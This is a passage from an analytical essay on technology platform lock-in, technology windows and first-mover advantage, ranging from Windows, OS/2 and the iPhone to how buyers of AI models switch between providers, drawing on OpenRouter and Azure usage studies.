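Critics disputed the figure of 70,000. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, found 8,301 "productivity" programs listed on Amazon. After removing programs for other systems and repeated versions of the same product, it counted at most 1,300 for Windows, excluding games and educational software. The objection has some force, because someone who finds the twenty programs they need on OS/2 has little use for thousands more on Windows. But Amazon's listings omitted a good deal of older and specialised software, and the same exclusions would also have reduced the counts for OS/2 and Mac OS.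 Jackson's argument depends on a large gap between Windows and its rivals, not on the exact totals.

The behaviour of computer manufacturers is better evidence than the counts. In 1995, while IBM still hoped that OS/2 could rival Windows, it calculated that its PC business would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales if it did not install Windows 95. Microsoft ignored the prices of other PC operating systems when it set the price of Windows 98. The executive in charge of its sales to manufacturers had told colleagues in 1996 that their main competition was piracy.

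### IBM's attempt with OS/2

OS/2 is a better test of the barrier than Apple's Macintosh. A Windows user who wanted a Mac had to buy a new computer, usually a more expensive one, whereas OS/2 ran on ordinary PCs. IBM also had money and close ties to corporate customers. It developed OS/2 with Microsoft and introduced it in 1987, before the two companies fell out and became competitors.

IBM had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the system by 1998, according to the *Testimony of John Soyring* by Soyring (1998), an IBM executive who had run its development. He testified that the 1994 version, OS/2 Warp, could run on several processors at once and had other advanced features before Windows offered anything similar. Yet in 1996, OS/2 accounted for about 6 percent of PC operating systems sold worldwide and Microsoft's products for about 92 percent. IBM stopped recruiting publishers that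 year. It kept OS/2 for a niche, mainly banks, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98. (The court's peak share for OS/2, 10 percent, hardly fits with a Microsoft share above 90 percent in every year, so the peak was probably brief or the figure rounded.)

IBM had a technical advantage on the quality side of the switching condition, but many customers would have used OS/2 for the same letters and spreadsheets as before. The advantage also shrank as Microsoft added similar features to Windows.

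IBM then tried to reduce the network benefit of Windows, as Honeywell had done with IBM's mainframes in the 1960s. By 1992, OS/2 could run existing Windows programs, so a buyer gave up little by choosing it. But this also removed publishers' reason to write for OS/2, since one Windows version would serve users of both systems. Collins reported that Soyring admitted under cross-examination that the feature had been a double-edged sword.

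The compatibility ended with Windows 95, which introduced new programming interfaces, the commands programs use to get the operating system to do something. IBM invested massively in copying them but failed. There were thousands of these interfaces, and Microsoft kept adding more, so a rival that finished copying one set would already be behind. New Windows programs therefore did not run on OS/2, and few publishers had written programs for OS/2 itself.

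Switching to OS/2 cost less than switching to a Mac, but the cost was still considerable. A company had to retrain its staff, replace programs and convert files. Manufacturers already included Windows with nearly every PC, so a customer who chose OS/2 often paid for two operating systems. IBM also had to pay makers of printers and graphics cards to make their products work with OS/2.

IBM could not make up the difference by cutting its price, because an operating system is a small part of the cost of a computer. Suppose that, per machine, an office values OS/2's better engineering at $100, loses $150 because new Windows programs won't run, and must spend $80 on retraining. Switching would leave it $130 worse off if the two systems had the same price. Microsoft charged $89 for an upgrade to Windows 98. If both systems sold for that price and IBM gave OS/2 away instead, the office would still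 be $41 per machine better off staying with Windows.

OS/2's failure isn't a clean test of network effects, however. Soyring, who was testifying against a competitor, also blamed Microsoft's contracts, many of which he said barred publishers from using Microsoft's programming tools, or the ready-made code that came with them, to build OS/2 versions of their products. A publisher that had relied on this code might have to rewrite much of its program. If he was right, Microsoft had deliberately created part of the barrier. Microsoft also charged manufacturers less for Windows if they cooperated. IBM and Gateway, which had resisted its wishes, paid more than Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

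The cause of the barrier matters because a regulator can act against a restrictive contract but can't easily give a new system 70,000 programs.

### Why platforms outlast their challengers

OS/2's defeat was part of a longer pattern. In the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) examined thirty years of the computer industry and concluded that the important competition had been between platforms more than between firms. This explains how the PC platform could keep growing while IBM's position in it declined.

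Mainframes had already shown how long a platform can last. In 1964, IBM launched the System/360, a family of compatible computers, so a customer that outgrew a small model could buy a larger one and keep its programs and data. The managers of all IBM's existing computer lines opposed the project, but the System/360 brought in more revenue than any other computer product line for more than two decades. IBM repeatedly replaced the machines during that time but kept them compatible.

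Platforms last for decades partly because customers rarely replace everything at once. An office might buy new computers this year, printers next year and accounting software the year after. Each purchase has to work with what the office already owns, so there is rarely a time when switching platforms is cheap. Suppliers face a similar problem, because their products and their staff's skills suit the existing platform.

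A company trying to replace a platform must therefore offer replacements for most of these things at once. Entering with a single component is much easier. Compaq needed only to build a good computer, because Microsoft, Intel and hundreds of other companies supplied the rest. Bresnahan and colleagues add that even an open platform, which anyone can build for, can have high barriers to a completely new system. IBM faced these barriers with both the PS/2 and OS/2.

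The challengers that did better usually began with different customers, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes, to engineers before it competed for IBM's business customers. Personal computers spread among hobbyists before they reached offices. In a new segment, the old platform has no installed base and buyers have nothing to replace. By the time the newcomer reaches the incumbent's customers, it has users and programs of its own.

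Indirect entry can take a long time. IBM's mainframe business faced no serious challenge until about ten years after the company decided to build the PC, and even then it came more from makers of minicomputers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for technical work) than from PC companies.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also describe "divided technical leadership", in which different firms lead in different essential parts of one platform. IBM had designed nearly all of its mainframe system and could decide when and how it changed. In PCs, Microsoft led in operating systems and Intel in processors, while Compaq and others competed to design the computers. Each firm depended on the others but could not direct them. A firm that is strong in one part of a platform can also threaten the leader in another. Microsoft, for example, feared Netscape's web browser because programs written for the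 browser could run on any operating system that had it.

Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that these changes had greatly increased technological competition in the industry. In the same year, Jackson found that Microsoft had a monopoly. The two conclusions are compatible. Many firms were improving the PC, and some might eventually have weakened Windows, but customers in 1999 had no practical substitute for it.

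### How well lock-in predicted the outcome

Lock-in predicted shares of the desktop market well. Microsoft kept its share of Intel-compatible PCs above 90 percent for a decade. That decade included years when OS/2 was ahead in several technical respects, although many customers may not have considered it better for their own work. Rumelt therefore had good reason to tell Jobs in 1998 that Apple could not expect to win the PC market from Windows.

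The theory was much less useful for predicting which firm would profit. In 1984, an analyst who correctly saw that the IBM PC had become the standard could easily have concluded that IBM would earn most of the money. Arthur's model would not have corrected the mistake, because nobody in it owns a technology. Katz and Shapiro's work on compatibility is a better guide, since it suggests looking for the part of the system that rivals can't copy. Even so, the analyst would have had to judge that Compaq could reproduce IBM's BIOS and that IBM would later fail to reproduce the Windows interfaces. Those judgments depended on engineering, law and how fast Microsoft changed its product, which the theory doesn't cover.

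Microsoft's hold on the desktop also did not indicate where the next large market would arise. In 1999, the US District Court concluded that handheld computers and "smart" phones would not limit the price of Windows for the foreseeable future, because it expected most people who bought them to keep a PC as well. This was a reasonable answer to the legal question, and people did go on buying PCs. But it did not rule out phones becoming a huge market of their own, in which a library of Windows programs counted for little and Apple could succeed with the iPhone. Jackson did observe that software leaders often lose their position to a technological advance that makes their whole product category obsolete, rather than to a rival within it, and Jobs had told Rumelt much the same thing the year before.

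## How technology shifts open windows, and who gets through them

Rumelt's warning to Jobs drew on only half of his thinking about strategy. In his interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he complained that most strategy concepts are static. Market share, entry barriers and scale explain why a company on high ground can defend it, but not what happens when an earthquake raises the valleys and sinks some of the peaks. Rumelt thought such earthquakes were common in business, and said that researchers had neglected the study of them, which he called "strategy dynamics".

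In his view, a company can reach much higher profits either by inventing something, which nobody can count on doing, or by exploiting a change in technology, tastes, laws, resource prices or competitors' behaviour. He thinks most successful companies do the latter. They "take a position" by investing in resources the change will make more valuable, before anyone can calculate the return. A company that waits for certainty will be too late to profit. He said of the leaders in his electronics interviews that the winner is "not exactly the first mover but the first to get it right".

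Jobs had given a more specific account in a 1992 talk at MIT, while running NeXT. According to the transcript in *Notes* (2021), he said a "technology window" opens when several advances, usually from different places, combine to make a much better product possible. In his experience, a company then needed about five years to build the product and had about another five to exploit it. Starting too early was expensive. Apple spent $100 million on the Lisa computer on the way to the Macintosh, and NeXT's first computer, the Cube, sold only 10,000 units.

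The timings are rough. Jobs's examples included the Apple II, which he said had lasted fifteen years, and Microsoft's DOS, which had lasted ten and would easily last another five. Unlike the economists, he thought products lasted because they were hard to make, and he estimated that Microsoft had taken eight or nine years to catch up with the Macintosh. On his view, a leader is safe until its rivals finish the engineering, whereas lock-in can protect it long after that.

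### Why an installed base counts for less in a new use

In 1999, a challenger to Windows on the desktop had to make up for some 70,000 missing programs. That gap didn't matter to a company making a portable music player, because people didn't want to run desktop software on one.

The switching condition can include this with one more term. Let k be the fraction of the incumbent's installed base that is still useful in the new use. A buyer then chooses the entrant if

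q_E − q_I > s(k·n_I − n_E) + c

In the earlier example, each user added 2 to a product's value, the incumbent had six more users than the entrant, and the switching cost was 3, so the entrant had to be better by more than 15. Suppose the incumbent has six users and the entrant has none. In a new use, most buyers have nothing to replace, so the switching cost is zero. If a third of the installed base is still useful, the entrant must be better by more than 4. If none of it is useful, the better product wins. The incumbent's product may also be worse in the new use, as a desktop operating system would be on a device with a small battery.

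The window closes as the winner gains users. Once six people have adopted the new product, a later rival must be better by more than 12 to attract even a first-time buyer. Arriving early helps only if people adopt the product, and the Cube's 10,000 buyers gave NeXT very little protection against later rivals.

An entrant may later use its new customers to compete in the old market. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) uses this process of indirect entry to help explain why dominant computer firms eventually declined. Suppose the entrant gains ten users in the new use, and half of the software written for them is also useful to the incumbent's customers. Those ten users count as five in the old market, so the entrant has to be better by more than 5, instead of more than 15, to win over one of the incumbent's customers.

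The second step doesn't always follow. The iPod gave Apple a large new business, but a library of songs didn't help an office that needed Windows programs.

### The iPod and the iPhone

The iPod's most important part was a tiny hard drive made by Toshiba. Apple's head of hardware found it on a visit to Japan in late 2000, according to Commoncog's *The Shape of a Technological Window*. It could hold about a thousand songs, while a portable CD or tape player held about a dozen. Apple engineers began work on a music player in January 2001.

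People already wanted portable digital music. Magazines had covered the file-sharing service Napster widely, and many people kept music on their computers but couldn't easily carry it around. Rumelt calls this a "value denial", a product that people want and companies could supply, but that nobody sells. Other firms sold MP3 players before Apple did. The record companies and music shops had many of the resources needed to build a digital music business, but they didn't want to because downloads threatened their existing sales. Jobs knew the entertainment industry but had no record label or chain of shops to protect.

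The window did not bring Apple immediate success. Apple sold 150,000 iPods in the first quarter, then cut the price by $100 and replaced the mechanical wheel with a touch-sensitive one. The first models worked only with Macs, which few people owned. In 2003, Apple released its iTunes music software for Windows, so Windows users could buy an iPod without changing computers. Apple used compatibility to reach a rival's customers, as Honeywell had done with IBM's mainframe software.

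Even Jobs had not expected consumer electronics to support Apple. In a 1992 talk, he said that very few consumer electronics products sold more than a million units a year. He calculated that selling two million units at $500 each would bring Apple a billion dollars, and it would still need to find the other $7 billion of its revenue elsewhere. The iPod later sold tens of millions of units a year.

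By 2003, Apple's managers had noticed that people carried both an iPod and a phone. In 2004, Apple agreed to work with Motorola to put iTunes on Motorola's handsets, which would have made them almost as good as an iPod. Apple's engineers were also studying phone technology, a tablet computer and touch screens that respond to several fingers at once. Jobs combined this work into the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007.

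According to Commoncog, other people had already made the basic discoveries behind the Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone, so Apple could concentrate on turning them into products. This was still hard. An engineer needed months and a couple of dozen prototypes to make a touch-screen keyboard that people could type on, and Apple would have cancelled the iPhone without one.

The first iPhone had no copy and paste, worked on only one American phone network and did not allow apps from other companies. Jobs resisted such apps at first, but within four months Apple announced it would release tools for outside developers. The App Store opened in July 2008, when Apple also released a faster model. Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive, considered the iPhone incomplete until then.

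The App Store helped Apple keep its customers, as the library of Windows programs had helped Microsoft. In the switching condition, apps written only for the iPhone increased the network benefit of staying, and apps an owner had already paid for increased the switching cost because they would not run on another company's phone.

Google got through the same window with a different business model. It gave its Android software to phone makers and earned money from searches and from fees on app sales (Colvin, 2024, *The ghosts of 'Wintel'*). Although few people carry two phones, developers can write apps for both systems, so both attracted many apps and neither took the whole market.

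Microsoft failed to carry its dominance in PCs over to smartphones. It expected phones to develop like PCs, with one company's software on other companies' machines, and lost years before it understood the new market. It bought Nokia's phone business to catch up and sold it in 2016. Bill Gates has said that Microsoft missed being the dominant mobile system "by a very tiny amount". He may be right, but even a small early gap would have grown large as developers chose Apple and Google.

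### Why established companies miss windows

Established companies often lose to newcomers, which is surprising given their brands, money, engineers and customers. Even when they are late, they should be able to copy whatever succeeds. Bresnahan and colleagues review the usual explanations. Economists traditionally point to cannibalisation, in which a new product takes sales from the company's old one. An incumbent with a profitable product therefore gains less from the new one than an entrant with no existing sales to lose. This explanation fits the record companies well. Luck is another possibility, since no company can be sure of designing the right product during an upheaval, but it does not explain why incumbents fail to copy the winner afterwards.

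In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark proposed an explanation based on how companies organise their knowledge. They distinguished a change in a product's components from a change in its architecture, the way the components fit together. Their example was a maker of ceiling fans faced with the portable fan. Both products have blades, a motor and controls, so the company seems to have all the expertise it needs. But its departments are organised and communicate in ways that suit the ceiling fan, and its engineers may not notice which of their assumptions no longer hold. A new component can be easier for such a company to handle because everyone can see that it is new.

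Clayton Christensen's explanation, in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), is that companies pay too much attention to their best customers. Established disk-drive makers sold large drives to mainframe manufacturers, which wanted more capacity. The first smaller drives held less, so these customers had no use for them, and managers who asked for money to develop them could not point to any buyers. New companies sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers. The drives then improved until they were good enough for the established companies' customers too.

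Both theories raise the question of whether a company held back by its old habits and customers could create a separate division with its own staff and let it behave like a start-up. IBM did this with the PC and Microsoft did it with the web browser. Bresnahan and colleagues, including Henderson, use these cases to argue that a separate division may succeed and still not survive, because some assets belong to the whole company. For instance, a firm has only one reputation, so the PC division's failures also worried IBM's mainframe managers.

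Microsoft understood by the spring of 1995 that the internet might make Windows less important. Netscape's browser was nearly a year ahead, and Microsoft believed it had only a short time before Netscape set the standard. It built an internet division of about 4,500 people, exempted it from the company's slow development process, and nearly matched Netscape's quality in about two and a half years. It also used its power over computer manufacturers to make them include its browser, Internet Explorer, and keep out Netscape's.

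The new browser division's success made its conflict with the Windows division worse. The Windows division wanted the best software to run only on Windows 95, to give people a reason to upgrade. The browser division needed to reach everyone, including people with Macs and older versions of Windows, or Netscape would keep those users. Microsoft also wanted AOL, the largest American internet provider, to distribute Internet Explorer. AOL refused money and demanded a place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft agreed, which badly damaged its own online service, MSN.

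Microsoft's top managers sided with the browser division while Netscape was a threat. Once Microsoft was ahead, they gave the browser to the Windows division, which let the commitment to other operating systems lapse. Many internet specialists left. Microsoft therefore won the browser market, but other companies built the web's most profitable businesses, such as search.

Bresnahan and colleagues do not call this a mistake. The decision protected Windows and Office, which they describe as "the two largest profit streams ever created", and nobody knows whether an independent browser division would have earned more than it cost those businesses. They also admit that their theory doesn't explain why Microsoft returned to its old business instead of converting the company to the new one. The case shows that an incumbent can see a window, reach it with enough people and money, and still turn back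 for sensible reasons.

### Intel and the iPhone chip

In 2006, Jobs asked Intel to make a chip for the iPhone, which was still in development. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, refused. He later explained that "no one knew what the iPhone would do" and that Apple insisted on a price below Intel's forecast cost.

Such a forecast depends heavily on expected sales, because designing a chip costs the same however many the company sells. Suppose the design costs $100 million, each chip then costs $10 to make, and Apple offers $15. If Apple buys 10 million chips, Intel earns $50 million over its manufacturing costs but loses $50 million overall. If Apple buys 200 million, Intel makes a profit of $900 million. With these figures, Intel would be right to refuse an order for an ordinary phone, as most phones were in 2006, but would miss a large profit by refusing the iPhone.

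Colvin reports that Otellini knew phone chips would be important. But Intel was earning record profits from chips for PCs and data centres, and a phone chip would have taken capital and some of its best engineers away from that business. Christensen's theory fits this fairly well, since Intel's existing customers had no use for a cheap, low-power chip. Cannibalisation is a weaker explanation, because hardly anyone in 2006 would have bought a phone instead of a PC.

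The refusal was only one of Intel's errors. Phones need chips that use little power, and the British company Arm had a design that suited them better than Intel's x86 design. Intel already made Arm-based chips for BlackBerry phones, but Otellini stopped this work so that Intel could build an x86 phone chip instead. David Yoffie, a Harvard professor who was on Intel's board, recalls that the company expected a competitive product within a year and did not have one within a decade. "It wasn't that we missed it," he told Colvin. "It was that we screwed it up." Intel had lost billions by the time it gave up on phone chips in 2016.

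Accepting Apple's offer might not have changed the outcome much. Apple later designed its own phone chips, so it could have dropped Intel after a few years unless Intel had kept manufacturing them. Intel's decision to abandon Arm probably mattered more, because nearly every phone maker adopted Arm's technology.

### What studies of timing have found

Individual cases can't show whether entering early is generally an advantage. Marketing researchers once thought it was. *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986) analysed 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer products and found that brands that entered later tended to have smaller market shares. The pattern held for another 47 brands in 12 categories.

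Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that such results were misleading because research on pioneers often left out failed brands and relied on companies' own accounts of who came first. If five of ten market pioneers fail and the survivors have an average share of 30 percent, a researcher who studies only the survivors will report 30 percent, although the average for all ten is 15 percent. A company that enters second and outlives the pioneer may also describe itself as the first.

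Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 categories through historical records. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was much lower than other studies had reported. The early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better in the long run.

This supports Rumelt's view that being first matters less than getting the product right, but it doesn't show that a company should wait 13 years. Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders because they had become leaders, while the pioneers include every company that came first, whether or not it succeeded. A fair test of waiting would also count the many late entrants that never became leaders.

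Late entrants still need a reason for buyers to choose them. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, mention Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneering razor brand, through continual innovation, and Nestlé's Taster's Choice, which overtook the first freeze-dried coffee by finding a better position in the market.

The disk-drive research by Christensen and colleagues is closer to the AI market, because the technology changed quickly and the data include the companies that failed. They tracked each company's models year by year and estimated how its choices affected its chance of survival. Companies that entered shortly before the dominant design emerged had an advantage. That design combined four innovations. Two were architectural, such as sealing the disks and the heads that read them inside a dust-free case, and two were improved components, both motors.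 The architectural changes had the stronger effect on survival, which is consistent with Henderson and Clark's argument.

Where a company entered mattered as well as when. An earlier analysis by Christensen, which used a different measure of success, gave these rates:

| Entry strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New market, proven technology | 65% |
| New market, new technology | 38% |
| Established market, new or proven technology | 11% |

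The switching condition predicts the gap between new and established markets, since an entrant in a new market faces little or no installed base. The difference between the first two rows suggests that companies should avoid taking both risks at once. Christensen and colleagues (1998) combined the two results and proposed that entrants do best when they bring a new architecture to a new market.

Competition changed once the design had settled. In 1984, the cost of making a typical drive differed by as much as 40 percent between the largest and fifth-largest producers, and small companies survived because their products suited particular customers. By 1990, the gap was below 5 percent, drives were more alike, and companies competed mainly on price and on how quickly they released new models.

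Leadership changes slowly in more ordinary markets. Golder and two other researchers followed the leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. According to ARF's summary, *Key elements of long term market leadership*, half of the leaders lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product, and almost none regained it.

### The problem of hindsight

In hindsight, almost any success can look like a window of opportunity seized. Rumelt told McKinsey Quarterly that the next big thing Jobs had said he was waiting for turned out to be Pixar and then the iPod. But Pixar had released *Toy Story* in 1995, three years before Jobs made the remark. Apple also launched several products that failed, and Commoncog notes that it cancelled many other projects before anyone outside the company heard of them, so Jobs's successes alone don't show how often he thought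 he saw a window.

Other companies' failed attempts to move early are also easy to forget. After 1998, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, tried to move the company into new businesses, largely by buying telecommunications and wireless firms. This looks much like Rumelt's advice to take a position before a change arrives, and wireless did become enormous. But Yoffie says that Intel spent $12 billion on these acquisitions and that every one failed.

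Even good data on current adoption may not reveal which technology will become standard. In 1982, 43 percent of new disk-drive models had a flat motor under the disks, and 42 percent used a "stepper" motor to position the heads. Manufacturers had largely abandoned the stepper by 1987, but by 1990 nearly every new model had the flat motor. The choice of components had no significant effect on whether companies survived.

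A few forecasts are on record, and they are more useful than stories told afterwards. In his 1992 talk, Jobs said that NeXT's window was finally open because of software that let companies write their own programs five to ten times faster. He thought NeXT had four or five years before it met a true competitor, and he wanted to reach $1 billion to $2 billion in revenue in that time. NeXT's revenue in 1991 was $127 million, so it had to double three years in a row to reach $1 billion.

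NeXT stopped making computers in 1993, and Apple bought the company at the end of 1996. The forecast was badly wrong about NeXT but much better about technology, because NeXT's software became the basis of the Mac's operating system and later of the iPhone's. Someone who believes in windows of opportunity can say that this one was open and NeXT failed to get through, or that it opened several years later. Both explanations are reasonable, which is a weakness of the theory, because no result in the 1990s would clearly have counted against it.

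In his interview, Rumelt thought that companies were overestimating demand for video on the new 3G phone networks, and he favored audio streaming and location-based search. Both became popular, but so did video, mostly on faster networks. He also presented location-based search as an opportunity for wireless companies, but Apple and Google gained far more from it. He gave no date or sales figure, so nobody can judge exactly how accurate his forecast was.

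In December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Commoncog asked whether windows were open for generative AI, virtual reality and augmented reality. It suggested checking whether the form of a good product was clear and whether the basic research was complete. The second check would have been misleading for AI, because the research was far from complete and a company that waited for it to finish would have missed the growth of the first mass-market assistants. Commoncog did warn that the idea fits consumer electronics best and might not apply to pure software products.

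### How to test for a window in advance

In a proper test, the forecaster would first specify the change in technology, the new use it makes possible, the date by which a new leader should appear, and what would count as failure. For example, the forecast would fail if the old leader also leads in the new use after five years, or if the new use attracts few customers. The forecaster would then have to follow every company that tries to enter, as Christensen and colleagues did with disk drives, so that the record includes the companies that fail.

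The forecaster should predict which company will win separately from whether a window is open. As NeXT's case shows, a window can be open even though a particular company fails to get through it, and a single forecast that covers both claims is too easy to defend after one of them proves wrong.

The results also need a baseline, because leaders sometimes lose their position without a major change in technology. The brand study gives a rough one. If half of all leaders lose their place within 12 years, at a steady rate, about 25 percent lose it in any five-year period. If losing half takes 52 years, the figure is about 6 percent. If a forecaster names ten markets where a window is about to open, new leaders might emerge in three of them within five years. With a baseline of 25 percent, someone picking markets at random would do at least that well almost half the time. Random picks would match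 six new leaders out of ten only about one time in fifty, so that result would be much stronger evidence.

Consumer brands are a poor guide to how often leaders change in AI, where changes are probably much more frequent. If a new model takes first place every few months, a forecast that the leader will change within a year is almost certain to come true, so its success would not be evidence about windows. The forecaster would have to predict something less routine, such as a company gaining and keeping most of the customers in a use of AI that barely exists today. There are also only a few frontier developers, so one change of leader among them would prove little. A better test would cover many separate uses of AI and record who led each one on the day of the forecast.

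## Whether buyers of AI models switch

A company that buys raw model output through a programming interface can sometimes change supplier by editing one line of code, because its software sends text to a model and receives text back. It has much less to lose by switching than a PC owner who left Windows in 1999 and gave up access to some 70,000 programs. If switching is really that easy, no developer can keep its customers once a rival offers something better or cheaper.

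An engineer at Google made a version of this argument in an internal memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which leaked in May 2023. Earlier that year, the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had offered only to researchers, had also leaked, and volunteers had quickly learned to adapt it at very little cost. The engineer predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Open-weight models have indeed stayed close behind the best closed ones, trailing them by about four months on Mozilla's estimate. But the prediction about customers has so far been wrong. By August 2026, they were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of more than $100 billion a year, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

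### The argument from identical products

*Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on free models. It starts from the Bertrand paradox, an old economics result about firms that sell identical products.

Suppose two labs can each process a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for $2, and both charge $5. If buyers see no difference between the labs, one can charge $4.90 and take every customer. The other can then charge $4.80 and win them back, and the cuts continue until both charge $2. Economists call this a paradox because two firms are enough to remove all the profit. At $2, neither lab earns anything towards the cost of training its model.

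Narayanan and Kapur think that inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, meets the conditions for this unusually well:

- The products are alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and buyers can check this on hundreds of benchmarks.
- The sellers' costs are alike, because research ideas spread quickly and the labs spend similar amounts on training.
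- Nobody has a local monopoly. A railway could be the only line in a valley, but a lab can serve customers almost anywhere.
- Sellers can change their prices at any time, and competition from models just behind the frontier makes collusion unlikely.
- Switching costs almost nothing, because routing software can send a request to any developer's model.

If all this is true, the right-hand side of the switching condition is close to zero. Any advantage in quality or price is then enough to win a buyer, and lock-in cannot occur at the model layer.

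Narayanan and Kapur's argument is about a mature market. They accept that labs can charge more while computing capacity is scarce and each new round of training produces a better model, but they expect both conditions to pass. They also doubt that the labs could make up for thin margins with high volume. If investors put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure and want it back within five years, a net margin of 5 percent would require sales of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's output. They conclude that labs will try to earn their profits from products that are built on the models and are harder for customers to leave.

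They support the theory with the history of railways, electricity, telecommunications and airlines, where the companies that built the infrastructure kept little of the value it created. But their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks that in several of these cases regulators, rather than competition, held profits down. If he is right, the history is weaker evidence about AI, which governments regulate much less closely than they did railways.

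### What buyers did in 2025

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tested several of these claims on records of actual use. Their main source was OpenRouter, the routing service, which sells access to nearly every model available through a programming interface. They added records of individual companies' use from Microsoft's Azure cloud, up to June 2025. (Two of the four economists work for Microsoft and one works part-time for Amazon.)

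Usage on OpenRouter shifted rapidly between models in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Developers' shares also shifted. Anthropic's peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent around midyear, and xAI, the developer of Grok, took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model in late August.

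Other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that models are interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet closed models kept most of the market. The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell to 25 percent by December. (The paper's introduction gives a share below 30 percent throughout, which doesn't match these figures.) If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones on average, a 25 percent share of tokens amounts to only about 3 percent of spending.

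Companies on Azure also relied heavily on one model. The share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent two years later. But most of these companies used a single model for over 90 percent of their work on the platform, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. This is weak evidence of loyalty to a developer, however, because nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A company that used two OpenAI models counted as using several models, although it had only one supplier.

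Rapid turnover suggests that switching is easy. But if it were, we would not expect buyers to pay ten times as much for a model with the same scores, or to send nearly all their work to one model.

Part of the conflict disappears because a company can use one model for almost everything at any given time and still replace it every few months. If a thousand companies each give 95 percent of their work to the same model and all switch to a new one in the spring, they will look loyal in the figures for any single month but not in those for the year.

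The price gap needs a different explanation. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers distrust open-weight models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or a lack of customer support. Buyers probably also have less reason to switch when the bill is small compared with wages. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour uses $5 of closed-model tokens in that hour. An open-weight model would save $4.50, but if it wasted three minutes of the programmer's time, that would cost the company $5.

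Open-weight models also allow a direct test of the Bertrand argument, because many companies can run the same model. At the end of 2025, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 such models, yet their prices for the same model varied widely. When a seller cut its price by 1 percent, its sales rose by only about 1.1 percent, whereas the Bertrand argument implies that the slightest cut wins every customer. Even this response may overstate how closely buyers watch prices, since OpenRouter's own software sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The sellers aren't offering identical products, however, because they differ in speed, reliability and how they handle customers' data.

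Closed-model developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and they usually price a new model about the same as the one it replaces. Yet the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, because new models offered the same ability for less. Three of the study's four economists published a later version in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in Taylor (2026), *summer 2026 journal of economic perspectives freely available online*, repeats the findings on turnover and on the price of open-weight models.

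### How fast a model version loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a longer study of OpenRouter, measures the turnover more exactly. It followed 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A model version is a fixed set of trained weights, released on a given date and sold under its own name, so it answers a question as well today as it did on its first day. If its share of revenue falls while its price stays the same, that is most likely because buyers have found something better.

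Zhang and colleagues focused on frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at launch, and tracked their revenue share from four weeks after launch. The typical one lost half of its share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty, and had about 4 percent of the original share left after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, climbed to 18 percent of paid revenue on the platform and then fell to under 1 percent within a year of its launch.

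Versions lost much less revenue than market share, because the market was growing quickly. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept a twelfth of its share earned about as much as before. The median version still on sale after a year had lost 8 percent of its revenue. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big developers did. If it had grown only as fast as their total revenue, the median loss would have been 67 to 78 percent.

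Model versions lost share because customers changed models, not because apps with old models lost business to apps with new ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 277 apps and found that versions lost share inside each app nearly as fast as on the whole platform. When a new frontier version became popular in an app, it typically entered the app's ten most-used models within a week of release.

Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, as a fixed reference. They assumed the appeal of these versions stays constant, so any fall in their share measures how much the alternatives have gained. They divided that gain among the products whose share had grown.

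The estimate ranges from 76 to 90 percent when the minimum age of the reference group is set between 12 and 45 weeks, and is about two thirds under a different definition of the frontier. The sample is small, since only 28 frontier versions were still on sale after a year. In the basic model, a tenth of the loss goes to the developer's own newer versions. That share is about a third if the model allows for customers who prefer to stay with one developer.

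Individual launches can differ a lot from this average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that almost all the users it gained came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it barely affected the leading models from OpenAI and Google. These customers switched versions quickly but stayed with Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusual because it had held more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter, but its case shows that a developer can have loyal customers even when its versions are short-lived.

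### Why versions fade at different speeds

Zhang and colleagues explain the rate of decline with a simple formula:

rate of decay = buyers' sensitivity to capability × rivals' growth in capability

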